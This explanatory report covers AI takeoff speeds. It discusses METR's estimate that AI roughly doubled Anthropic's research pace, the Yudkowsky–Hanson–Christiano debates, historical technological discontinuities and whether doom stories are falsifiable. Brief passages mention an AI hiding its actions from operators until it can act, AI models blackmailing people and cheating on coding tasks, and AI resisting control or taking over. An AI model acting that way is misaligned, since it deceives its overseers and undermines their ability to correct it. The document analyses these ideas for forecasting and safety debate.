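| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across alternative analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
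| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it |

The main estimate implies that Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it had previously made in two. The confidence interval covers the uncertainty within one method of analysis. Across methods, the estimate varies from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9.

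METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the estimate from Anthropic's models alone may be the better guide. The first explanation wouldn't require a large error. If the index appeared to rise by 10 points a year and then by 19, the acceleration would be a factor of 1.9. If the true earlier rate was 13.6 points, it would be only 1.4.

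The estimate also relies on models that the public can't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, which the assessment calls Models 2, 3 and 4, whose training finished between July and October 2026. They matter because one unusually good model can look like a change of pace. Suppose an index that normally gains 10 points a year gains 19. Its rate may have risen to 19 points a year, or it may have made a single jump of 9 points on top of its usual 10, in which case it will gain only 10 the next year. thezvi argues that the public models alone could still fit a single jump with Claude Mythos, but that the later internal models rule this out. That is a reasonable reading, although it relies on a handful of models over a few months.

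### Compute and the part due to AI

Anthropic has been increasing its training compute for years, so the earlier pace already includes the effect of steady growth. Training compute could explain the acceleration only if it had started growing faster. METR saw figures for training compute in many areas of Anthropic's work and is confident that faster growth wasn't the cause. Anthropic redacted the detailed description of the data, so outsiders can't repeat the check. Other causes also remain possible, such as more staff, more compute for experiments or better methods that people would have found anyway.

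METR's guess is that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It considers this number very uncertain and thinks that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. With a total acceleration of 1.9, the increase over the earlier pace is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72. AI would then have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is the figure that the authors of AI 2027 use in their revised forecast. Other combinations give quite different results:

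| Total acceleration | AI causes half of the increase | AI causes 80% | AI causes all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.05 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 1.9 | 1.45 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 2.9 | 1.95 | 2.5 | 2.9 |

These figures cover only the change since the baseline period. The baseline pace already includes any help AI gave before October 2025, so the full benefit compared with having no AI could be somewhat larger.

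AI is speeding up AI research mainly by assisting people. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI working alone can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, but they saw "signs of life" suggesting that it may do so soon.

### Reasons for doubt about the assessment

METR gives several reasons why it could be wrong. AECI measures performance on well-specified tasks. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* describes these as tasks that can be graded automatically or by a language model. Progress on messier work may not have sped up as much. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, meaning the best models score too close to the maximum for further improvements to show.

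The baseline is another weak point, because Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly from 2023 to 2025. But METR could also have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates seem to have risen further very recently and AECI has at times grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects. METR's staff disagree about the evidence, but most of those who worked on the assessment now think a doubling is likely.

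Outsiders can't settle the disagreement because, by METR's account, Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements and details of possible bottlenecks. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but it acknowledges that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than it should. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR itself didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

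Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining the exact causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster too. Disclosure does have that drawback, but the redactions also prevent researchers at rival companies, who are best placed to dispute the estimate, from seeing what it is based on.

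Bot Mutiny describes other limits on METR's independence. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One member of the team declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and capabilities. The check would have helped identify what caused any speed-up, since moving chips from safety research to capabilities research could speed up progress without any help from AI. A second team with the same access would be valuable, though none of this shows that the estimate is wrong.

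### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic had published lower estimates before METR's. According to thezvi, the system card (technical report) released with Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 gave an acceleration of at least 1.5. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7. METR says its figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The three numbers are therefore successive estimates from much the same data and don't independently confirm one another.

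In its August Risk Report, Anthropic had addressed a slightly different question, which was how much faster AI was making research. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic described its research as significantly faster with AI but not yet twice as fast, and that it had become less confident of this because its task-based tests were saturating. The private version was less clear-cut. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that its central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but still considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version.

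These estimates are all too uncertain for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to matter scientifically, but it could matter in practice if a company's safety commitments depend on the number. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures the share of the company's AI research that its model Claude leads under human supervision, but not how fast the research goes. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that this share had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude models made the ratings themselves, which is a reason for caution. Even if the 26% is accurate, it can't explain a 1.7-fold speed-up alone. If the work led by Claude took no time and everything else went at its old speed, research would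 be only 1 / 0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. Most of the gain would have to come from AI's help with work that people lead, which agrees with what Anthropic's staff told METR.

The amount of code is an even less direct measure. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per person per day as they did from 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, nonetheless infers from the increase that coding agents have more than doubled what each researcher achieves. He assumes a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

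A simple calculation shows why that assumption matters. Suppose coding used to take a third of a researcher's time, and coding and other work combine with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1. Eight times as much code would then double output, since 8^(1/3) = 2. But if AI writes twice as many lines to do the same job, the real increase in code is fourfold, and output rises only about 1.6-fold.

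Employees' estimates are much higher. The Indian Express reports that users of Anthropic's best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. These answers came from informal Slack polls, and METR considers them very weak evidence. A May review by METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks Anthropic to disclose the question it asked and how long staff spent on their answers, and to state its own view using a precisely defined quantity.

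Even a real twelvefold gain in labour wouldn't contradict METR's estimate. If σ is 1 and labour has a weight of one-third, twelve times the labour on the same compute raises research effort only about 2.3-fold. The increase would be smaller if the answers were exaggerated or σ were lower.

### Tests outside Anthropic

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) looked for acceleration across the industry using four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon, a combined index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a coding test. For each measure, the researchers fitted eight curves to the earlier data, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date, and checked how well each curve predicted later results.

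Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fitted well, so Epoch couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

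This acceleration began in 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, used more reinforcement learning and let models spend more compute on each answer. There was little evidence then that AI sped up its developers' work. A better method can therefore more than double the rate of improvement without AI doing much of the research, which is a good reason to treat METR's 80% as a guess. The two findings are compatible because much of METR's baseline already falls in the period of reasoning models, so its figure of 1.9 measures a further acceleration at one company.

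WeirdML, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Developers haven't concentrated on training models for such conditions. Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. But the result supports METR's warning about well-specified tasks, since the three measures that did accelerate mostly cover mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers.

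METR's experiments provide the best evidence on individual productivity, but they are old by the standards of this field. Experienced open-source programmers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Between February and June 2025, AI made tasks take 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

METR began a larger experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for developers from the first study and by 4% for new recruits, meaning they worked about 1.2 and 1.04 times as fast, respectively. Both confidence intervals include no effect.

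METR doesn't trust these later results, partly because the keenest users of AI were reluctant to take part. Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. People who run several AI agents at once also find it hard to say how long a single task took.

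The small gains in these experiments are compatible with a large acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026. The experiments studied open-source maintainers using earlier tools, while Anthropic's staff use unreleased models and far more compute to run them. The experiments also fit METR's view that causes other than AI were important in late 2025.

In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues tested something closer to full automation in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Repeating one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar outcome. Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, and Anthropic has since trained newer models, but the outcome is what one would expect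 if AI speeds up research mainly by doing the engineering while people decide what is worth investigating and whether a result is sound.

### Distance from a self-sustaining loop

If METR is right, the feedback loop may be weaker than Cunningham and colleagues estimated. Their figure of 0.6, where 1 is the threshold, depends on the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported. If AI has made research only 1.7 times as productive over the same 16 points of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the gain per point falls from about 9% to about 3%, and the strength of the loop to about 0.2. If much of the extra effort is duplicated work, so that research takes almost three times the effort to go 1.7 times as fast, the strength is about 0.4.

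But these are averages, and METR thinks AI's part in the acceleration has grown over time. If the entire 1.7-fold gain had come with the latest three or four points, the loop would already be near the threshold. METR sees a significant risk that better models will bring faster acceleration, because it found no clear bottleneck that would prevent this in the next 12 months. It isn't confident in that finding, and its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic provided more detail.

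To estimate how strong the loop is now, outsiders would need to know how much AI's contribution grew from one model to the next. Anthropic may soon publish some of this. McCandlish said on 5 November that the company would release its own analysis of how fast it is progressing "in the coming weeks".

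## Progress as the sum of many innovations

Some economists and forecasters expect AI's abilities to come from thousands of separate improvements in methods, tools, data and hardware. They think its economic effects will also depend on things like laws, management and physical equipment. On this view, no single quantity decides whether or when take-off happens, and even a precise measurement of one company's feedback loop would leave out most of what determines the course of AI.

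Changing one part of a total that has many parts usually has little effect on the total. Reducing Suffering's *AGI continues default trends* gives the example of a world economy made up of 100 equally important components. If one grows tenfold while the others stay the same, the total rises by only 9%. According to the essay, aircraft improved suddenly because flight depends on fairly simple physical principles, but computers and the world economy have never made a similar jump.

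### Hanson and Yudkowsky on lumpy progress

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reviews Hanson and Yudkowsky's argument about this from 2008 to 2013, including blog posts, a live debate in 2011 and Yudkowsky's paper on the returns to self-improvement. Hanson agrees that change will be rapid once AI can replace nearly all human workers, but he expects it to be spread across the world, whereas Yudkowsky thinks one system could leave all the others behind. Hanson thinks that could happen only if AI progress is unusually lumpy, meaning that most of it comes from a few large advances.

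Suppose AI has to become a thousand times better on some measure. If this takes ten innovations that each double performance, a team with one innovation that its rivals lack has AI that performs twice as well as theirs. If it takes a thousand innovations that each improve performance by about 0.7%, the same team is only about 0.7% ahead.

In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, Hanson appeals to a large literature on research and innovation, which finds that most of the value usually comes from many small advances. He accepts some exceptions, including nuclear weapons and the origin of humans. Yudkowsky's evidence for his side was AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go without drawing on what people had learned about it, and played better as a result. Hanson replied that one big earthquake shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how often big earthquakes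 happen. Two large advances in a row would be stronger evidence.

Yudkowsky asked what would change Hanson's mind "short of the world actually ending". Hanson proposed a test based on paper citations. In most fields, the distribution of citations has nearly the same shape once each paper's count is divided by the average for its field and year. If machine learning were much lumpier than other fields, a few of its papers should have an unusually large share of the citations. Hanson predicted that they wouldn't. He later noticed that the test might be flawed, because citations might depend on a paper's rank within its field rather than on the size of the advance. The test would also miss anything a company kept secret.

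Besides the frequency of large advances, Yudkowsky's case rests on an argument about self-improvement. In a 2008 passage quoted in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, he claimed that an AI that rewrites its own algorithms should either run out of improvements quickly or "go FOOM", meaning improve explosively. Anything in between would need returns to diminish at exactly the right rate. The growth equation for software supports this claim in the long run. But the first thousandfold gain looks fairly similar whether r is slightly above or below 1, so a gradual acceleration doesn't need the rate to be so exact.

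The history of language models hasn't settled whether AI progress comes from a few great insights or many small ones. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has described GPT-4 as improving on GPT-3 through many small changes, which is what Hanson would expect. But both models use the transformer, a single and fairly simple idea. Much of the gain also came from more compute, which doesn't fit either category very well because it means spending more on a known method.

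### Christiano's argument from weaker versions

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano argued that before anyone has incredibly powerful AI, someone will have merely very powerful AI, which will already have transformed the world. His main reason is economic. Suppose a developer can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, someone could have raised half as much to train an AI that would radically transform the economy, and collected six months of enormous profits. Investors would be unlikely to pass up those profits.

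Replying to the essay in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky accepts that weaker versions of a technology come first but denies that they must have a proportionate effect. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their successful aeroplane, but these weren't machines that flew 80% slower. No earlier cryptocurrency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas handled 10% as many transactions.

He finds three gaps in the inference from similar technology to similar impact:

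- A program can share most of its technology with earlier ones and still be far more capable. AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero, added little to existing methods but broke the trend in Go performance.
- A small difference in ability can cross a practical threshold. An AI that can hide 95% of its actions from its operators has reason to wait, while one that can hide all of them can act.
- Feedback can turn a small difference into a huge one, as when a nuclear reactor's multiplication factor goes from 0.999 to 1.001.

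Yudkowsky also doubts that weaker AI would show up in economic growth, because regulations and slow adoption would get in the way. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day does little good when approval and distribution take most of the time. He concedes that a company might earn money for six months from a superhuman translator before someone builds far more powerful AI, but this wouldn't double the world economy.

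Christiano has a reasonable answer to the Bitcoin example. In his exchange with Yudkowsky, he says that making something valuable generally takes "a lot of stuff", and that this becomes an extremely strong regularity in big industries such as machine learning (Yudkowsky and Christiano). Few people were working on cryptocurrencies before Bitcoin, so a small group could find something everyone else had missed. An overlooked advance of that size is less likely in a field where thousands of well-funded researchers are looking for one.

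Yudkowsky and Christiano argued longest about chimpanzees. Yudkowsky points out that human brains are built much like chimpanzee brains, yet only humans have built nuclear plants. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so simple changes could make them much better at both. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares this to a company that makes brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. Sales rise overnight when it finally does, but a company that cared about profit would have set one up already. AI developers are trying to make their systems useful, so they should leave fewer such easy gains unused.

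Yudkowsky stresses that a fairly small change to a brain was able to produce abilities far wider than those evolution had selected for, and thinks AI researchers might stumble on something similar. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* calls the argument weak as it stands. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.) One reason is that humans may owe their success more to sharing discoveries across a population than to individual intelligence. The chimpanzee case shows that sudden jumps are possible, but it is a poor guide to how likely they are when people are deliberately working towards the result. Christiano puts the chance of a fast take-off at about one in three.

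### Counting jumps in past technologies

AI Impacts, a research project, tried to replace such analogies with a systematic count. According to Discover, its founders came from the University of California, Berkeley, and Yudkowsky's institute, and offered $50 to $500 for strong examples of abrupt progress. They collected about ninety suggestions, some from social media and some from image searches for steep graphs.

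The results are in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). For each case, the researchers chose a measure, such as the height of the tallest building, and extended its past trend as a straight line or an exponential curve. They then calculated how many years early each new record had arrived. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. If it now reaches 800, it has made 100 years of progress in 5, a discontinuity of 95 years.

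They called a discontinuity substantial if it was at least 10 years and large if it was at least 100. They also judged whether each one was robust, meaning that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to be a real departure from it. Among 38 trends, they found 88 substantial discontinuities, 39 of them large. Only 14 were both large and robust, and ten events produced them:

| Event | Measure | Size of the jump |
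|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | Over 1,000 years |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Ship size | About 400 years |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 years |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 years |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 years |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 years |
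| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 years |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy for a given weight | About 7,000 years |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 years |
| YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 years |

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) found at least one large, robust jump in 32% of the trends it studied. On average, such jumps made up 14% of a trend's total progress. Grace writes that they were more common than she had expected, though still not very common. The two AI trends in the study had none. Chess ratings rose smoothly from 1984 to 2018, and AlexNet, a neural network famous for its success at labelling images in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend.

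Some of the jumps support Christiano's view, because they occurred in things that nobody badly needed. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its holds. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air but was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. More generally, the 16 measures that tracked a single feature of a product, such as a ship's size, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. Nuclear weapons are a counterexample, since governments badly wanted more powerful explosives, although the weapons didn't clearly make explosive power cheaper.

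Transatlantic flight helps explain why both sides of the debate can cite the history of aviation. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly as fast as a record-breaking ocean liner in 1909, but it could travel only a few hundred feet. Speed and range then improved gradually. Aeroplanes did not affect the transatlantic speed record until 1919, when they could fly far enough to make the crossing and beat ships by a factor of about four. The jump would have looked sudden to anyone who followed only the record, but tracking the progress of aeroplanes could have made it predictable. Grace makes the same point about intercontinental missiles. If AI follows this pattern, smooth progress in its components could still have sudden effects, but people who track the components may get some warning.

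### The limits of the historical count

The researchers looked for trends likely to contain jumps, and AI Impacts (2019) says the resulting collection is probably heavily skewed towards them. The 32% is therefore a loose upper bound for technology in general.

*A prior for technological discontinuities*, by Nuño Sempere, avoids some of this bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. Sempere judged that 19 of them had a discontinuity and that 12 of these (24% of the sample) were big. He guessed that about a third of the big ones, or roughly one technology in ten overall, would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard. However, his judgements mostly come from reading encyclopedia entries. He raised his estimate for AI to about 30% based on intuition, and noted that such rates might apply only as long as humans do the research.

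Measuring jumps in years also makes them hard to find in fields that already move fast. For language models, training efficiency has doubled about every eight months. At that rate, a ten-year discontinuity would require a sudden gain of about 33,000-fold, and a hundred-year one would require 150 doublings. A commenter on Sempere's post imagined a secret American project that had spent about a trillion dollars on AI, when the largest known projects cost about $100 million. Spending was already growing so fast that the project would have been less than four years ahead of the trend. It would hardly count as a discontinuity in this study, although it could easily transform the balance of power.

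Smooth progress can also be invisible to the people it affects. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten objects that, in hindsight, someone can always find a measure, a group and a period that make progress look like a straight line. DeepMind's staff could have drawn such a line for their Go programs, but nobody outside the company could see it.

Progress changed pace sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a discontinuity. With the superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, for example, the rate of improvement rose from 0.41 to 5.7 degrees a year. Grace describes the pattern as a quick observation that still needs checking. Reasoning models seem to fit it, since they started from a higher level and then improved faster. This is perhaps the most useful result for AI, because a jump in capability may be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards, even if most of that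 progress comes from small steps.

Relying on scale doesn't guarantee smooth progress either. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* considers the possibility that AI will be more like big ships or buildings than like lasers or nuclear weapons, because developers will mostly scale up existing technology. But building heights tracked the available technology very poorly. After the Egyptian pyramids, nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. When builders are far below what their technology allows, the next record depends on who decides to pay for it.

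### Broad automation instead of automated research

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett apply the many-parts view to the economy in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). They agree that AI able to automate all research and development (R&D) would be very valuable, but deny that R&D would be its most valuable use.

From 1988 to 2022, output per unit of labour in the United States grew by about 1.9% a year. Erdil and Barnett attribute around 0.2 percentage points of this to private R&D and about the same to public R&D, so research accounts for only about a fifth of the growth. Investment in machines, buildings and other capital accounts for around half. Much of the rest comes from better management, practical experience and the spread of existing knowledge.

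By their figures, a 1% increase in labour raises output by about 0.6%, roughly five times the effect of a 1% increase in R&D. Doubling the effective workforce would raise output by about 52%, compared with about 9% for doubling R&D. Companies also capture only part of the value of their research because others copy it, which gives them more reason to use AI for ordinary work.

Erdil and Barnett argue that researchers' jobs will be among the harder ones to automate. They examined 14 tasks performed by medical scientists and judged that only 6 could be done by abstract reasoning alone. The others include tasks such as handling samples, operating equipment and directing studies. Erdil and Barnett predict that AI will take over a large share of ordinary jobs before it can replace researchers, so the public will notice a long series of disruptions before any explosive growth.

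Their figures for the past don't show how much research could contribute in future. If AI increased the contribution of R&D tenfold and all else stayed the same, productivity growth would rise from 1.9% to about 5.5% a year. Medical science is also a poor stand-in for AI research, most of which takes place on computers. Anthropic reports that AI already leads about a quarter of the company's AI research, under human supervision. This suggests that AI research could be an exception to the expected order of automation, though it doesn't refute the forecast, which is about complete automation of research.

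For AI research itself, Erdil and Barnett's argument relies on shortages of compute. They cite an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing and calculate that a similar value would end a software explosion before efficiency had risen tenfold. If labour and compute have equal weights in the production function for research, research effort can rise to at most about five times its starting level. They admit that nobody has a good estimate of the elasticity for AI research, so the manufacturing figure is little more than a starting guess.

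They also pointed out that programming tools had already automated parts of research without dramatically accelerating it. This was a fair point in 2025, but it is weaker now that METR tentatively attributes most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI.

### From invention to everyday use

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing applications, and spreading those applications through the economy. They argue that each has its own speed limit.

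Researchers can publish new methods quickly, but Narayanan and Kapoor warn that researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas, so more papers don't necessarily mean more progress. Turning a method into a dependable product takes real-world experience. Where mistakes are dangerous, as with self-driving cars, developers can gain this experience only by extending the product's use gradually. Diffusion then depends on how fast people and organisations change. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because their owners had to redesign buildings and working practices around electric motors, not just replace the steam engine. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI's economic effects to unfold over decades, and they favour policies that make society more resilient.

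Suppose a technology takes 2 years to invent, 3 to turn into a product and 15 to spread. Inventing it instantly would only shorten the wait from 20 years to 18. But automated researchers might also produce inventions ten times as often. After the delay, ten times as many would be spreading through the economy at once, unless institutions could handle only a limited amount of change. Slow development and adoption are therefore more likely to delay an acceleration than to prevent one.

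Their account also applies much better to the wider economy than to AI companies, which can use their own new models almost immediately. Yudkowsky would add that a sufficiently capable AI wouldn't need anyone's permission to act. If he is right, slow diffusion limits the benefits of AI more than its dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will gain that kind of power, so here the two sides disagree about how powerful AI will become rather than how quickly it will spread.

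### When one part multiplies the others

The example of 100 economic components assumes that growth in one leaves the others unchanged, but research results can improve every other component. If all 100 grow by 2% a year, the economy is 22% larger after ten years. If automated research raises their growth to 20% a year, the economy reaches about six times its original size in the same period. It would still be the sum of many parts, but one input would determine how fast they all grew.

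Economists call tasks weak links if they hold back output however well everything else is done. Jones and Tonetti built a model in which machines gradually automate the production of both goods and ideas, and calibrated it on historical data. In the model, growth accelerates very slowly. In an earlier version of the paper, output is only 4% higher in 2040 than it would be without the acceleration, and 19% higher in 2060. The acceleration is slow because people, who improve slowly, still perform some essential tasks, so the result depends on how long they continue to do so.

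This means the many-parts account can still contain a decisive variable. *AI's most important number has never been measured* argues that the possible gain from AI in knowledge work depends on the share of the work that has to stay human, which nobody knows. This applies Thorstad's point about bottlenecks to office work. Existing studies record how people spend their time now, not the minimum that only they can do. Defenders of the many-parts account could fairly reply that the share differs between industries and changes as people reorganise their work, so no single figure describes the whole economy.

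The historical averages have a similar weakness, because in every past case humans did the research. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected Moore's law to continue at its usual pace even after superintelligence arrived. Yudkowsky once asked him whether minds running a million times as fast as ours would still need a year and a half to design the next generation of chips. If thinking were the only input, they would need about 47 seconds.

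Defenders of gradual progress can point out that other inputs still take time, since factories take as long as ever to build and experiments as long as ever to run. They can also say that earlier inventions accelerated research without causing an explosion. The printing press shortened the doubling time of European book production from 104 years to 43, and AI Impacts found clearer evidence of a faster trend than of a sudden leap. But the press only helped people do research, whereas a fully automated researcher would replace them.

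In reply, Christiano accepts that AI will eventually produce runaway growth, but expects systems that are mediocre at improving AI to come before systems that are great at it. This argument doesn't depend on treating AI like earlier inventions. Yudkowsky agrees about the order but thinks the gap could be a month, or possibly only an hour.

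## Whether a take-off story can be proven wrong

If Yudkowsky is right that AI could go from mediocre to great at improving AI within an hour, nobody will have much time to check his account before the event. Critics often call take-off stories unfalsifiable for reasons like this. A claim is falsifiable if it rules out some possible observation, so that the observation would count against it. In arguments about AI, "unfalsifiable" can mean any of four charges:

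- The story predicts nothing distinctive before the event, so believers and sceptics expect to see the same things until it happens.
- Its supporters can always move the date.
- When an expected effect doesn't appear, they say that AI hasn't reached the necessary threshold yet.
- The people who would check the story can't see the evidence.

A story can deserve one of these charges without deserving the others.

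### Dates, thresholds and hidden evidence

Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, recalls that Yudkowsky once claimed nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". Because the claim included a date, it could be proven wrong, and it was. Shariatmadari adds that a serial doom-monger can still be right. The failed prediction is a good reason to distrust Yudkowsky's dates, but it provides little evidence about whether AI can improve itself explosively.

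Revising a date can be legitimate. The AI 2027 forecasters graded their own predictions and have moved their dates in both directions as data came in. The problem arises when a forecaster faces no consequences for being wrong. If someone announces every five years that there is a 50% chance of take-off within the next five, one period without take-off doesn't refute the forecast. After three such periods, though, that forecaster has assigned a combined probability of only 12.5% to what actually happened, while a rival who said 5% each time has assigned it 86%, so the record favours the rival by about seven to one.

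Supporters of loop stories can easily use the threshold defence, because a loop that is slightly too weak can for years look much like one that is just strong enough. *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed at open-ended AI research. A sceptic can take this as evidence of a lasting bottleneck in research judgement, while a believer can reply that the agents were one or two model generations too early.

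Believers in a take-off story can reasonably reply that the threshold hasn't been reached yet if they also say where it lies and how to measure the distance to it. Without a number, they could give the same reply after any delay. Cunningham and colleagues put the strength of the loop at about 0.6 and the threshold at 1. If later measurements stayed well above 1 and progress didn't accelerate, their model would be wrong.

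Hidden evidence is a different problem, because people inside a company may be able to test a claim that outsiders can't. METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic is one example. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report on a July 2025 workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held for researchers, forecasters and policy experts. They write that the public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". They also think research could accelerate enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems start operating outside the company. Anyone who accepts that possibility can't treat a lack of public evidence as strong evidence against take-off.

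Companies could fix part of this by reporting how long they use a model internally before releasing it, how they divide research spending between staff and computing, and how often people have to step in when AI does the work. But some of these signs would arrive late. Toner and colleagues warn that AI could sideline human researchers before hiring patterns change.

### "Unfalsifiable stories of doom"

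Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that the case for catastrophe in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts nothing distinctive before the event. Their criticism is not about take-off speed. The 2025 book, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of his institute, argues that if companies keep using anything like present training methods, they will produce AI with preferences very different from human ones, and that once such AI is more powerful than people, it will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

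Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory that makes testable predictions about earlier systems, and call the theory in Yudkowsky and Soares's book "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes none. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as proof. They also accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of explaining data only after the fact. By their account, the two predicted neither language models nor how easy it would be to make systems this capable friendly, and then maintained that their theory had always been compatible with both.

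Barnett and colleagues call the theory untestable, but they also argue that it would most naturally predict AI systems plotting to kill everyone, and that people rarely if ever catch them doing so. If the theory does predict such plotting, it is testable, and the evidence so far is against it. The two complaints are consistent only if Yudkowsky and Soares made the theory untestable by reinterpreting it, which is roughly what the essay alleges.

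The book's online appendix does offer evidence, including cases of AI models blackmailing people or cheating on coding tasks. Barnett and colleagues answer that these failings are human rather than alien. S.K.'s point-by-point reply, *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, counters with the fixation on spirals that GPT-4o and some Claude models developed, which seems less human. Neither side specified beforehand which behaviour would count as alien, so each can fit most new examples to its own view.

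The demand for predictions about earlier systems applies fully to take-off stories, but the argument about alien preferences does not, because perfectly obedient AI could also cause a take-off.

The essay addresses take-off when it discusses what Yudkowsky and Soares call the "gap between before and after". They argue that developers can test their safety methods only on AI too weak to kill everyone, but the methods must then work the first time on AI that is strong enough to do so. Barnett and colleagues reply that most technologies develop incrementally. They expect a long middle period in which AI can resist control in some circumstances but can't take over the world. They compare such AI to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but couldn't defeat humanity. They argue that developers can find and fix problems during this period, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

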